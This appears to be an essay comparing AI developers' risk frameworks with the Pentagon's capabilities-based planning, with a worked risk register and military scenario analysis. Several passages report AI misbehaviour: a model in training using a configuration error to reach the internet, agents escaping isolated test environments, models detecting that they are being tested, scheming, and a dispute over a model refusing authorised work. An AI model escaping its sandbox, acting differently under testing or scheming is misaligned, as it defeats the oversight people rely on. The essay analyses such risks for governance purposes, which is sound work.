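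On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account of one incident. It is still better evidence about the monitoring than a replay of the July breach, because OpenAI had not designed the monitoring around this failure.

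By December, OpenAI was proposing capability limits that all companies would share. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a limit. The limits would rely mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other evaluations. Perplexity is a questionable choice because, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts, the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published. The evidence required at the first limit is more promising because it would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce these rules.

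**Google DeepMind** made parts of its Frontier Safety Framework vaguer in version 3.0, the version in the audit. The previous version set a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates. It also replaces the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". The new version lets the company justify a release by arguing that it adds little to the risk competitors have already created. However, Google DeepMind scored higher than any other company for monitoring risk factors outside the model being tested, such as its own progress in automating research.

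**The law** now requires some of the missing steps. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. California's SB-53 requires frameworks that cover internal deployment as well as public release.

OpenAI responded to both in May 2026 with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company identifies and analyses risks and decides whether to accept them. It commits OpenAI to estimating the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The company must also record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning no longer hold. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation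 of its approach.

The new document's severe harms include a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This is a much lower bar than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. But the section on accepting risk gives no acceptable probability for such an incident, and the words "single incident" poorly fit harm that builds up over years. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand, which seems right because the risk depends heavily on who uses the model and how.

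Audits are the weakest part of these arrangements. SB-53 requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require an independent audit. G42 commits to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised a review about once a year, but only of procedure, so the reviewer didn't have to assess whether the company's decisions were sound. Stelling and colleagues also found that none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

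### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a firm's AI agent does 10,000 office tasks a day, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful unauthorised action, such as deleting a customer's records. The firm should expect 36.5 harmful actions a year (10,000 × 365 ÷ 100,000). If monitoring stops 90% of them, 3.65 get through.

The firm decides it can tolerate five harmful actions a year, so its monitoring has to stop at least 86% of the agent's harmful actions. It records this in a risk register, a running list of each risk with its owner and safeguards. The register also includes other parts of the risk that a test of the agent wouldn't cover.

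| Part of the risk | Indicator and current value | Owner | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and monitoring | Harmful actions expected to get through: 3.65 a year | Head of operations | The estimate rises above 5 |
| People | Planted errors that staff catch when they check the agent's work: 85% | Head of customer service | The share falls below 70% |
| Organisation | Time from a clerk's order to a complete halt, in a surprise drill: 4 minutes | Chief operating officer | A drill takes more than 10 minutes |
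| Context | Systems that the agent can change: 6. Tasks a day: 10,000 | Head of IT security | The agent gets a seventh system, or more than 13,000 tasks a day, without a new assessment |
| Long run | Work that staff could still do without the agent, in a yearly exercise: 60% | Board of directors | The share falls below 50%, in which case the firm stops giving the agent new work |

The limit of 13,000 tasks follows from the first row. At about 13,700 tasks a day, the expected number of harmful actions reaches five a year, even if the agent and the monitoring stay the same. A better agent could also lead to more harm. If a new model made half as many mistakes per task but the firm gave it five times as much work, about nine harmful actions a year would get through.

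Unlike the other conditions, the long-run condition stops the agent from expanding rather than switching it off. It has to apply while half the work could still go back to people, because if the staff had forgotten how to do the work, the firm couldn't switch off the agent without letting its customers down.

The yearly average also doesn't show how the harm might be spread over time. If the 3.65 harmful actions a year happened independently, about three-quarters of months would have none. But a single bad software update could cause several years' worth in an afternoon, and the time it takes to halt the agent would then matter more than the average.

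### Three objections

A developer can use a broad register like this without giving every risk equal effort, which would be a serious mistake. If a team of ten spread its time evenly over fifty risks, each risk would get one person for one day a week, and the risk of a pandemic would get no more time than the risk of a rude chatbot. Campos and colleagues recommend sorting new hazards in stages and studying the most severe and probable ones in depth. Most rows in the example also belong to managers who would never have tested a model for dangerous abilities, so their work takes little time away from the people who do. A developer should still give its catastrophic-risk team a protected budget, because everyday problems produce more complaints and could draw resources away from it.

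Another objection is that the numbers are less precise than they look. The figure of 3.65 depends on a guess that the agent causes harm once in 100,000 tasks. If the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, between 0.365 and 36.5 harmful actions could get through each year, so the firm doesn't know whether it is within its limit of five.

Publishing the range is useful because it shows the firm that it should measure the agent's error rate before giving the agent more work. By a standard calculation, the firm would need about 370,000 consecutive tasks without a harmful action to be confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. At 10,000 tasks a day, this would take 37 days, and the firm could run the test in a copy of its systems where mistakes do no damage. If the firm had just called the risk "low", it would be equally uncertain but might not have noticed.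 However, someone could still copy the 3.65 figure into a board presentation and leave out the range.

The third objection, that no framework can justify confidence about extreme outcomes, is largely correct. Aviation engineers can support a claim of one failure in a billion hours because they test parts separately and airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year. AI developers have no comparable record, and a developer's next model may behave differently from its last. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that no current method can guarantee safety.

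A framework is better at showing that a plan is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. It can reveal that a release depends on a monitor nobody has tested, or that no one has the authority to switch the model off. It can also favour reversible steps, such as a small release before a large one. For the most extreme harms, a very low estimate may only mean that the assessors haven't found how the harm could happen. A developer should therefore not use such an estimate to justify removing safeguards.

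## How military planners moved beyond fixed war scenarios

Military planners also have to prepare for events they can't observe in advance, and like AI evaluators they long relied on a few fixed scenarios. A country can't wait for a war to find out what forces it needs, because new ships and aircraft take many years to build. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) therefore imagined particular wars in detail and assessed whether its forces could win them. In 2001 it announced a broader approach, which it only partly put into practice.

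### Two wars at once

During the Cold War, the Pentagon planned mainly around the Soviet Union. The defence analyst Paul Davis describes this as a shortcut in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). Planners assumed that forces able to fight the largest enemy could also deal with smaller ones. This worked reasonably well for decades because the Soviet Union could challenge the United States almost anywhere, on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so preparing for it produced a large and varied force.

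After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon needed another standard. In 1993 the defence secretary, Les Aspin, decided that the United States should be able to fight two major regional wars at nearly the same time, so that a second enemy wouldn't be tempted to attack while American forces were busy with the first. General Colin Powell had earlier suggested planning for two unnamed wars, one in the east and one in the west, but Aspin thought this too abstract. In practice, planners prepared for an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and a North Korean invasion of South Korea.

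Davis sketches a typical version that lasts about 50 days. Iraq threatens Kuwait, mobilises and invades, and American forces deploy to stop it. While they are still fighting, North Korea invades the South. The scenario fixes the enemies, the size of their armies, the number of days' warning, and the dates when American forces start to move and when the fighting begins. A full study also has to specify which allies will help, which bases they will offer, and what each side is trying to achieve. Planners can then work out how many divisions, ships and aircraft they need.

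Aspin's review had warned against reading the two wars too literally, but planners soon treated them as the requirement itself. They also assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean armies than seemed likely. A panel of outside experts concluded in 1997 that the Pentagon had concentrated its resources on an unlikely event, according to *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Meanwhile, American forces spent much of the decade on smaller operations, such as those in Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo.

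### One point in a space of possible wars

Davis's main criticism is that a title such as "Iraq invades Kuwait" covers an enormous number of possible wars. He sorts the assumptions that distinguish one war from another into six groups.

| Group of assumptions | Example of a question it covers |
|---|---|
| Political and military context | Who are the allies, and how much warning do they get? |
| Objectives and strategies | Will the enemy threaten neighbours that lend the United States their bases? |
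| Forces | How many tanks and aircraft does each side have? |
| Effectiveness of those forces | How well trained are the soldiers, and how willing to fight? |
| Environment | Is the fighting in desert or mountains, and in what weather? |
| Assumptions in the model of the war | How fast can an army advance, and how often do weapons hit? |

Davis calls the range of possible scenarios a scenario space, with each uncertain assumption as one dimension. A point scenario has a single value for every assumption, so it is one point in that space. The definition of success can also vary, and stopping an invasion within days takes different forces from driving it back months later.

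An invented example shows how a force that works in one scenario can fail in a slightly different one. An army invades at 35 km a day and stops once defenders have destroyed a certain number of its armoured vehicles. The United States has 20 aircraft in the region, and 12 more arrive each day once it gets warning. The aircraft spend the first day of the invasion dealing with the enemy's air defences. After that, each destroys eight vehicles a day. The aim is to stop the army within 100 km. All these figures except the 20 aircraft come from a larger example of Davis's. The table shows how far the army gets.

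| Warning before the invasion | 1,000 vehicles to destroy | 2,000 vehicles | 3,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 55 km | 75 km | 94 km |
| 5 days | 79 km | 117 km | 152 km |
| None | 127 km | 186 km | 234 km |

Suppose the official scenario is the one at the top right, with the largest army and 15 days' warning. The United States has 200 aircraft in place when the war begins, and they stop the army after about 2.7 days, when it has advanced 94 km. An army a third of that size would advance 127 km if it attacked without warning. Planners who looked only at the official scenario would conclude that the force is good enough, and they might think they had tested it against the worst case.

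The Pentagon's planning scenarios had a reputation for assuming the worst, but they did so only in some respects, which Davis considers one of the great ironies of Pentagon planning. An enemy preparing a very large army usually gives itself away, so scenarios with a big enemy army tend to include plenty of warning. The standard scenarios also gave American forces well-stocked bases to fight from. Adding a second war on another continent didn't solve the problem, because both wars could share the same favourable assumptions.

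Analysts often check a result by changing one assumption at a time, but this can also miss the danger. If planners start with an attacking army of 1,000 vehicles and 15 days' warning, the army still advances less than 100 km when they either triple its size or cut the warning to five days. When they do both, it advances 152 km. Davis therefore recommends varying all the inputs at once in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security*, a 2012 paper for RAND.

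But the number of combinations grows very quickly as assumptions are added. The table has two assumptions with three values each, which gives nine cases. Twenty such assumptions would give about 3.5 billion. In an earlier essay, *Exploratory Analysis*, Davis suggests borrowing statistical methods from industry, where engineers run a few well-chosen trials to find out which variables matter most, then run more trials on those. The aim is to find the combinations of assumptions that lead to bad outcomes, so that planners can do something about them. However, Davis acknowledges that military problems usually have more uncertain variables than industrial ones, and that the equations describing a war are uncertain too.

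### Capabilities-based planning, step by step

Capabilities-based planning is an attempt to build forces for all possible war scenarios instead of one. Davis defines it as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities for a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within a limited budget.

Planners begin with a long list of things that could plausibly go wrong. Davis's list for forces sent overseas has 15 entries, including the two standard wars, a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian threat to the Baltic states and an American attack on drug lords. The entries are only titles, meant at this stage to help planners imagine a wider range of situations.

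The planners next look for difficult missions that recur across the list, such as stopping an invading army quickly or destroying mobile missile launchers. They can leave out abilities that will develop anyway, such as air combat, which the Air Force will prepare for without a reminder from the Secretary of Defense. For each mission, they then list the assumptions that could vary, as in the table of invasions.

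They then choose a measure of success and a goal, such as stopping an army within 100 km. Davis insists that leaders should make this decision after seeing what different goals would cost. Intelligence about the enemy can inform the decision, but no one can deduce the goal from it.

The planners then draw up several ways to reach the goal and test each across the space. In the invented example, buying 80 more aircraft and keeping them in the United States would change nothing in the table, because only 12 a day can reach the region. Stationing 80 more aircraft in the region permanently would let the force meet the goal in six of the nine cases, up from four. This is consistent with studies that Davis cites, in which forces available in the first days of a war mattered more than another division or air wing.

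Success in six of the nine cases doesn't mean a two-in-three chance of success, because some cases are much more likely than others and nobody knows the true odds. The table also leaves out other factors. For example, if the enemy frightened the host country into closing its bases, the second option would lose most of its value. A good test would include that possibility, and planners might then consider long-range bombers or ships.

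Finally, leaders choose among the options within a budget. In an example Davis gives with invented scores, a package of small guided bombs and an extra squadron of F-22 fighters would each raise overall effectiveness from 5.0 to 6.2 on a ten-point scale, but the bombs cost $50 million and the squadron $600 million. Such scores depend on how much weight leaders give to each kind of war, to the condition of the forces, and to reassuring allies. Davis says there is no rigorous way to make these trade-offs, so he recommends looking for purchases that rank highly under many weightings.

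Davis objects to relying on one or two fully specified wars. He considers it a mistake to contrast capabilities-based planning with planning against threats, as people often do. Threats are the reason for having armed forces at all, and a planner who uses his method still studies China and North Korea.

### The four risks of the 2001 review

The US Department of Defense adopted much of this thinking in its *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), one of the strategy reviews that Congress required every four years. Officials had largely finished it before the attacks of 11 September, and published it on 30 September. The new approach concentrated on how an enemy might fight instead of who the enemy might be or where the war might happen.

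The change was only partial. The Pentagon still wanted to be able to defeat attacks in two regions at overlapping times, and to win decisively in one of them, if necessary by occupying the attacking country or changing its government. But it also sized its forces for defending the United States itself, deterring attacks in several regions, and carrying out a limited number of smaller operations.

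The review also introduced a framework of four risks. It defined each as an ability, so the risk is that the ability falls short. The indicators in the table are figures or measures that the review discussed.

| Risk | The ability in question | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | To recruit, keep, train and equip enough good people, and keep them ready | Time that personnel spend deployed away from home | Limits on that time, and enough units to take turns |
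| Operational | To achieve military objectives in a near-term conflict | Readiness for every assigned mission, including the smaller ones | New equipment, tactics and organisation, as well as more troops where they help |
| Future challenges | To invest in new capabilities and ideas for medium- and long-term threats | Time from designing a major system to fielding it, which had doubled since 1975 | Experiments, faster purchasing, and 3% of the defence budget for science and technology |
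| Institutional | To manage the department efficiently | Time it would take to renew all its buildings at the current rate: 192 years on average | Closing unneeded sites, better financial management, and a 67-year renewal rate for most of the rest |

The idea of force management risk came from the experience of the 1990s. The Pentagon had sent people on one operation after another while its active forces were shrinking, and its use of reservists had risen from 8 million to 12 million workdays a year. Because leaders believed each deployment was temporary, they didn't spread the burden across the whole force. Until late 1994, the department didn't collect joint figures, covering all the services, on how many people were deployed.

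The Department of Defense had relied on recruitment and retention rates to reveal problems with personnel. It called these lagging indicators and concluded that they show problems too late to prevent them. An exhausted mechanic may stay until her contract ends, for example, but the number of days she has spent away from home would give an earlier warning.

On operational risk, the review acknowledged that the Pentagon had designed and judged major parts of its forces against a narrow set of missions. A unit fully ready for a tank battle could be badly prepared for the peacekeeping it was actually doing. The department therefore promised a new reporting system that would cover every mission it assigned. The review also warned against relying on more troops to address every risk. An enemy with chemical weapons and missiles to deliver them would be very dangerous to an army of any size, so better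 defences and different tactics might help more.

Future challenges risk included the possible harm from doing nothing. If the Pentagon turned down a new technology because no current enemy required it, it would save money now but might lose an advantage later. Institutional risk is the least like an ordinary risk, because problems such as inefficient accounting don't lose battles. The department included it because waste uses up money it could spend on defence and weakens public support for the budget.

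The Department of Defense stressed that the four risks could not be assessed or managed independently. Suppose it keeps sending the same few transport crews to every small operation. Operational risk looks low as long as the crews keep coming back. Eventually some leave, and the department has too few crews for a major war. Spending to prevent this could take money away from research, which would raise future challenges risk. If four managers each worked separately to reduce one risk, they could easily increase another without noticing.

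The framework gave no method for adding the four risks together, so balancing them was a matter of judgement. The word "risk" could also conceal what leaders had decided. The 2012 RAND paper notes that officials who move money from one area to another often say they are accepting more risk in the area they cut. This may mean that they now think the area needs less money, or that it still needs the money and they are taking a chance by cutting it.

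### What the Pentagon did with the new approach

The 2001 review barely used the methods it recommended. Its study teams received their final instructions on 22 June, and most had to finish by mid-July. GAO found that the analysis of forces focused mainly on the near term, relied heavily on existing war plans and military judgement, and made little use of computer models. It covered the main combat forces but left out important support forces, although the country's most senior military officer considered these the area of highest risk.

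The department concluded that its current forces could carry out the new strategy at "moderate operational risk", though some combinations of wars and smaller operations would bring high risk. It published little about its assumptions on warning time or the length and intensity of the fighting, so readers couldn't tell how much the conclusion depended on them. The review also put off more than 30 issues for later study. GAO concluded that the department couldn't be sure it had balanced short-term against long-term risks.

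GAO did credit the review with a sound new strategy and unusually close involvement by senior leaders. Officials blamed most of the weaknesses on a lack of time. That is a fair excuse for the first attempt, but GAO found similar problems with the next review, published in 2006. It reported in 2007 that the Pentagon had not compared alternative forces using a common set of measures, and had not fully applied its own risk framework because it still hadn't developed the tools to measure risk.

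In 2002 the Pentagon began a more sustained effort to improve its scenarios, which Michael Fitzsimmons describes in *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), a monograph for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute. The programme's founders wanted a wider range of scenarios, with alternative values for the main assumptions. The early scenarios included these alternatives, but analysts made little use of them, and in 2005 officials dropped them to keep the documents short. Some of those involved thought this abandoned the programme's purpose.

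The programme recovered for a time. Around 2006, planners added a library of smaller, longer operations, such as counterterrorism and training foreign armies. For the 2010 review, they built three alternative futures, each with a different combination of conflicts spread over about ten years. These let the department study how one commitment would affect its ability to meet the next. The review also kept the four risks from 2001 and added a broader assessment of strategic, military and political risk. Political risk concerned whether allies would see American actions as legitimate and support them.

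In 2011, the Pentagon had to find large savings and decide which missions it could still afford. The scenarios were meant for this kind of decision, but leaders hardly used them. Fitzsimmons says this was because many commanders trusted their existing war plans more than hypothetical conflicts, some leaders wanted to discuss different wars, and the sets of linked scenarios were too complicated for meetings of a couple of dozen senior people. The same year, the office that did much of the detailed analysis withdrew most of its support. Its director, Christine Fox, was among those who thought the work depended too much on computer models that even their builders couldn't fully understand. Many officials also suspected that the services used the models to justify things they already wanted to buy.

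In 2014 the deputy defence secretary tried to revive the programme, but in 2017 the Joint Staff, which supports the country's senior military leaders, disbanded its scenario team. By early 2018 one official said the process had "completely unraveled". Fitzsimmons took part in some of these events and relies partly on anonymous interviews, so other participants might tell the story differently. He thinks the process was useful for developing individual weapons and capabilities, and failed mainly as a guide to overall strategy.

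By then, strategy had turned back towards named enemies. The 2018 National Defense Strategy, which replaced the four-yearly reviews, made long-term competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's main concern. This doesn't show that capabilities-based planning was wrong, because China had become much stronger since 2001, and planners can name one enemy and still vary the amount of warning, the allies and the enemy's tactics. But when the department returned to specific threats, it had already let much of its system for exploring those variations fall apart.

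This record is evidence about how well a large organisation can carry out broad planning, but not about whether such planning wins wars. Testing that would require comparing the forces it produced with those the two-war standard would have produced, and the Pentagon made too few distinct choices between them for a clear comparison.

### The case for keeping scenarios

Davis accepts that planners need concrete scenarios. People think harder about a war that could happen than about an abstract list of capabilities. A specific case also exposes practical problems, such as a port too shallow for supply ships, that a general goal like "be ready to deploy quickly" would hide.

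Scenarios also restrain spending. Without agreed limits on what to prepare for, people can use uncertainty to justify almost anything, because somebody can always imagine a war in which a particular weapon would be decisive. Capabilities-based planning could make this worse by encouraging people to imagine more wars. Davis rejects preparing for every possibility, which is why his definition includes a limited budget. But a limit on total spending doesn't determine which wars to plan for, and the services have strong incentives to favour the ones that make their own weapons look useful.

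A shared scenario makes the military services' requests easier to compare. Before 2002, each service generally justified its requests with its own scenarios, threat estimates and models. If the Army assumes three weeks' warning when it asks for tanks and the Air Force assumes none when it asks for bombers, nobody can tell from their studies which is the better purchase. This was part of the reason the founders of the 2002 programme wanted everyone to start from the same baseline.

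However, agreeing on a baseline also has drawbacks. According to Fitzsimmons, when the Army and the Marines both wanted a mission, the scenario might assign part of it to each, avoiding the hard choice it was supposed to inform. Officials could also argue endlessly about whether a scenario was likely enough to plan for, because nobody could prove them wrong. And since detailed scenarios take a lot of work, the department had to choose between a few detailed cases and many rough ones, and out of habit it tended to choose the detailed ones.

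As a compromise, the 2012 RAND paper proposes that analysts first explore the whole space of possible scenarios with simple models, then choose a few test scenarios that together contain the main kinds of difficulty. Davis calls these scenarios a spanning set. A force that passes every test should have a good chance in most of the wars that could happen. The whole organisation can then use the same tests to compare its options.

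In one study of long-range, non-nuclear strikes at short notice, analysts found three kinds of difficulty: responding in time, finding targets that move, and destroying targets buried deep underground. They set one test for each, and meeting all three was much harder than meeting the demands of a single standard war scenario. For example, a weapon fast enough for the first test might be useless against a bunker.

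The set of tests still depends on how well analysts explored the space. If their simple model leaves out an enemy's ability to jam satellite signals, for example, the tests will probably omit it too, and every option that relies on satellites will look better than it is. Analysts would also have to explore the space again as weapons and enemies change. The Pentagon's experience after 2005 suggests that organisations are most likely to neglect this step, because the existing tests still produce clear answers.

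## Where the military comparison holds and where it fails

Each of the four risks in the Pentagon's 2001 framework has a rough counterpart in AI, as the table below shows. Nobody appears to have published this mapping before, so its only support is how well the two risks in each row match.

| Risk in 2001 | Counterpart in AI | What a shortfall looks like | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
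| Force management | A developer's staff | Reviewers have so many alerts that they close some unread | Engineers can resign at short notice, and soldiers can't |
| Operational | Deployment context | A monitor fails to stop an agent from deleting customers' records | Commanders usually know where their troops are, but developers often don't know where customers use a model |
| Institutional | The organisation | The engineer on call has no authority to halt a test | The Pentagon was mostly worried about waste, while a badly run AI company can cause harm directly |
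| Future challenges | The long run | Next year's models arrive before the safeguards for them | The Pentagon feared having too few new abilities, but in AI a new ability can be the danger |

The Pentagon's four risk categories from 2001 do not cover harm to users or the public, because all four are shortfalls in its own abilities. If an AI developer copied them directly, a chatbot that deepens someone's delusions would count as a risk only if it made the developer less effective. An AI version therefore needs a fifth category for harm to people outside the organisation, with its own measures and its own owner. By contrast, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses effects on individuals, organisations and society, and leaves out military uses.

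### What carries over

The best-supported lesson is that planning around a few standard cases distorts preparation, and the evidence isn't only military. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list. In Britain, an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

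Standard cases are also hard to get rid of. According to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, the Pentagon still plans around two conflicts, although it now expects allies to handle the second.

AI evaluators can repeat the mistake that Davis found in the old war scenarios, which looked like worst cases but were harsh only in some respects. A cyber test with no filters and no active defenders can still understate the danger if no human expert helps the model. Evaluators should vary the attacker's skill, the computing budget and the defences together, at least in a version of the test that costs little to run.

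The lesson about late warnings also applies. If experienced safety staff are resigning, the problem that drove them out is probably months old. Anyone tracking the number of alerts that nobody had time to read would have noticed it sooner.

Lastly, work on one risk takes time away from work on others. Suppose a developer has six safety engineers who together work 240 hours a week. They spend 100 hours checking alerts from deployed agents and 140 hours designing tests for the next model. If customers start using twice as many agents, the alerts take 200 hours, leaving 40 for the tests. Today's customers are as well protected as before, so a manager who tracks only deployment sees no problem, but the next model will get a much weaker assessment.

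### When more capability means more risk

The comparison is weakest on what counts as danger. Military risk comes mainly from having too little capability, while AI risk often comes from the capabilities a model has, such as being able to break into computer networks. In 2001 the Department of Defense counted turning down a new technology as a risk. An AI developer who copied that rule would record a delayed release as a danger and might record no danger from the release itself.

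The Pentagon's current AI policy comes close to this. In a memo of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also ordered monthly reports on how quickly its main AI projects deploy. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank, considers the urgency of recent American policy appropriate and notes that China's army is also trying to adopt AI. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by speed of adoption rather than reliability. An army could lose a war either by adopting AI too late or by relying on a system that fails, and the memo gives no estimate of either risk.

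It also tells officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. These terms conflict with developers' restrictions on how customers may use their models. In February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over such restrictions. Anthropic was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the label two to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the military considered authorised.

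A month earlier, a judge in California had ruled a parallel designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she thought the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic in a way that was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The two cases concerned different rules, so the rulings don't directly contradict each other. But the ongoing dispute illustrates the problem with the 2001 definition, because a military customer can see a risk in a restriction that the developer considers a safeguard.

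The framework can still work despite this objection if a developer applies it to the ability to control models. Future challenges risk would then be the risk of training stronger models without being able to monitor, secure or stop them. Caution would usually reduce that risk.

Delay would still have a cost. CSIS recommends that evaluators ask whether a dangerous ability would also help defenders. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 2% chance of an incident that costs $1 billion, for an expected loss of $20 million. Six more months of work on safeguards would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $5 million. Waiting is then the better choice only if banks and hospitals lose less than $15 million in those six months because they can't use the model to find their own security flaws.

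Another military analogy does not have this problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reasons from nuclear arms control, in which the weapons are the danger and restraint reduces it. The paper acknowledges that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly, and uses this one partly because AI researchers already share some intuitions about nuclear deterrence. That makes the analogy easier to explain, but doesn't show that it is accurate.

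### Rival companies and unreliable weapons

A defence secretary has one chain of command and one budget, and can move money from tanks to research, but nobody can move OpenAI's money into monitoring at Meta. A company that spends more on safety may lose customers to one that spends less. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Anthropic's latest Responsible Scaling Policy makes any slowdown depend on whether rivals take measures that others can verify.

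The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the armed services have long competed for missions and money. Under the January memo, the department is to prefer competition between small teams to central planning. Governments could also take more control of AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the state was much more involved in nuclear weapons and space exploration than it is in AI. It cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing their models' weights.

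Still, the leading models come from rival companies, and a single state project would create its own risk by concentrating power. The objection therefore still applies to the industry as a whole, but it is weak within one company, where an executive can move staff and money between the four risks.

Military planners measure their forces against an outside enemy, but the AI model being assessed may itself be the threat. Unlike a tank on a test range, a model can often detect that it is being tested.

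Armed forces have to worry about their own equipment and people as well as the enemy, since weapons can explode in storage and soldiers sometimes spy for the other side. Apollo Research connects scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to existing defence principles that AI should be reliable and governable. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends borrowing from cyber security, since the danger can come from criminals who misuse a model or from AI agents that take undesired actions.

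Unlike generals, AI developers can also copy the system they are worried about and run it thousands of times. The objection therefore counts against the 2001 framework, which has no category for a weapon that acts against its owner, but not against everything armed forces know about safety.

### Unknown abilities and short schedules

An air force can order an aircraft with a range of 2,000 km and reject one that falls short. A developer can aim for a model that writes better code, but has to test the finished model to find out what else it can do. Capabilities-based planning starts with a mission and works out what equipment it needs, so it doesn't identify which unexpected abilities a developer should look for.

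Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) note in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its intended use, and have no standard test for vehicles in general. A general-purpose model has no intended use specific enough for that kind of approval.

Developers and customers can, however, set requirements for the system around a model, such as which files an agent may change, how quickly a monitor must raise an alarm, and how long a shutdown may take. A hospital could approve an agent only for booking appointments. This answers much of the objection, but an unexpected ability can still defeat the controls. OpenAI, for example, had specified isolated test environments, but its agents escaped from them.

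The difference in timing is easier to deal with. The custom of publishing a defence strategy review every four years began in 1993, according to CSIS. Over four years, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow by a factor of 4,096 if it doubled every four months, and by about 116 even if it doubled every seven months. Weapons last far longer than four years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that F-35 fighters and Columbia-class submarines may serve until late this century, and that planners have to estimate how science will progress over that time.

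But the four risks don't require a four-year schedule. AI Frontiers describes how financial institutions give each type of risk an owner and have the owners meet regularly to discuss new threats. An AI company could also assign owners and have them meet every month.

The objection about four-year reviews fails, but faster reviews are often based on less evidence. The Pentagon wants to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Showing that an agent rarely causes harm can take longer than that. The hypothetical office agent, for example, needed a 37-day trial. The military would have to start such a trial before the public release, run it faster, or deploy the agent before the trial ended.

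### The people who never enlisted

American soldiers volunteer for a job they know is dangerous, but the public has not agreed to bear the risks that AI companies create. If a terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims will have had nothing to do with the developer. AI Frontiers compares this to environmental damage, where the harm also falls largely on outsiders.

Civilians don't enlist in wars either, and when a country's defences fail, people die who had no say in how many aircraft it bought. So the important difference is probably who decides how much risk is acceptable, rather than who enlisted. Voters can remove a government that takes too many risks with their defence, but not the board of an AI company. People in other countries can remove neither. Legislators could narrow this gap by setting limits on risk, but the objection still holds until they do.

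The way military organisations weigh harm is a reason not to copy their tolerance for risk. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power and distinguished two scales for valuing harm. On the collective scale, only the total matters, so disabling one person for a year is as bad as disabling 365 people for a day each. The other scale treats each further day as worse for the victim than the last, which makes the year-long disability worse. Starr thought that democracies use both scales, while military organisations rely too heavily on the collective one. On a purely collective scale, a small convenience for millions of users would easily outweigh the harm to a few whose lives a chatbot ruins.

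### Capabilities-based planning for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues (August 2026) avoid several of these problems by rating the capabilities that governments should have in an AI crisis, rather than those of AI models. Each capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. Having more of these capabilities usually reduces risk, and one government can set priorities among them and build them to a specification.

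The researchers first assembled a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyber threats. They divided each class into eight combinations, using three questions with two possible answers each. For cyber threats, the questions were whether anyone intended the outcome, whether few or many people had access to the ability, and whether a human had to approve the decisive action. They then looked for a scenario to fit each combination, aiming for variety rather than likelihood and favouring more severe scenarios when several fitted.

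They then rated each capability in each scenario:

1. Does the scenario create a need for it?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How much would it help?
5. How much harm would using it cause?

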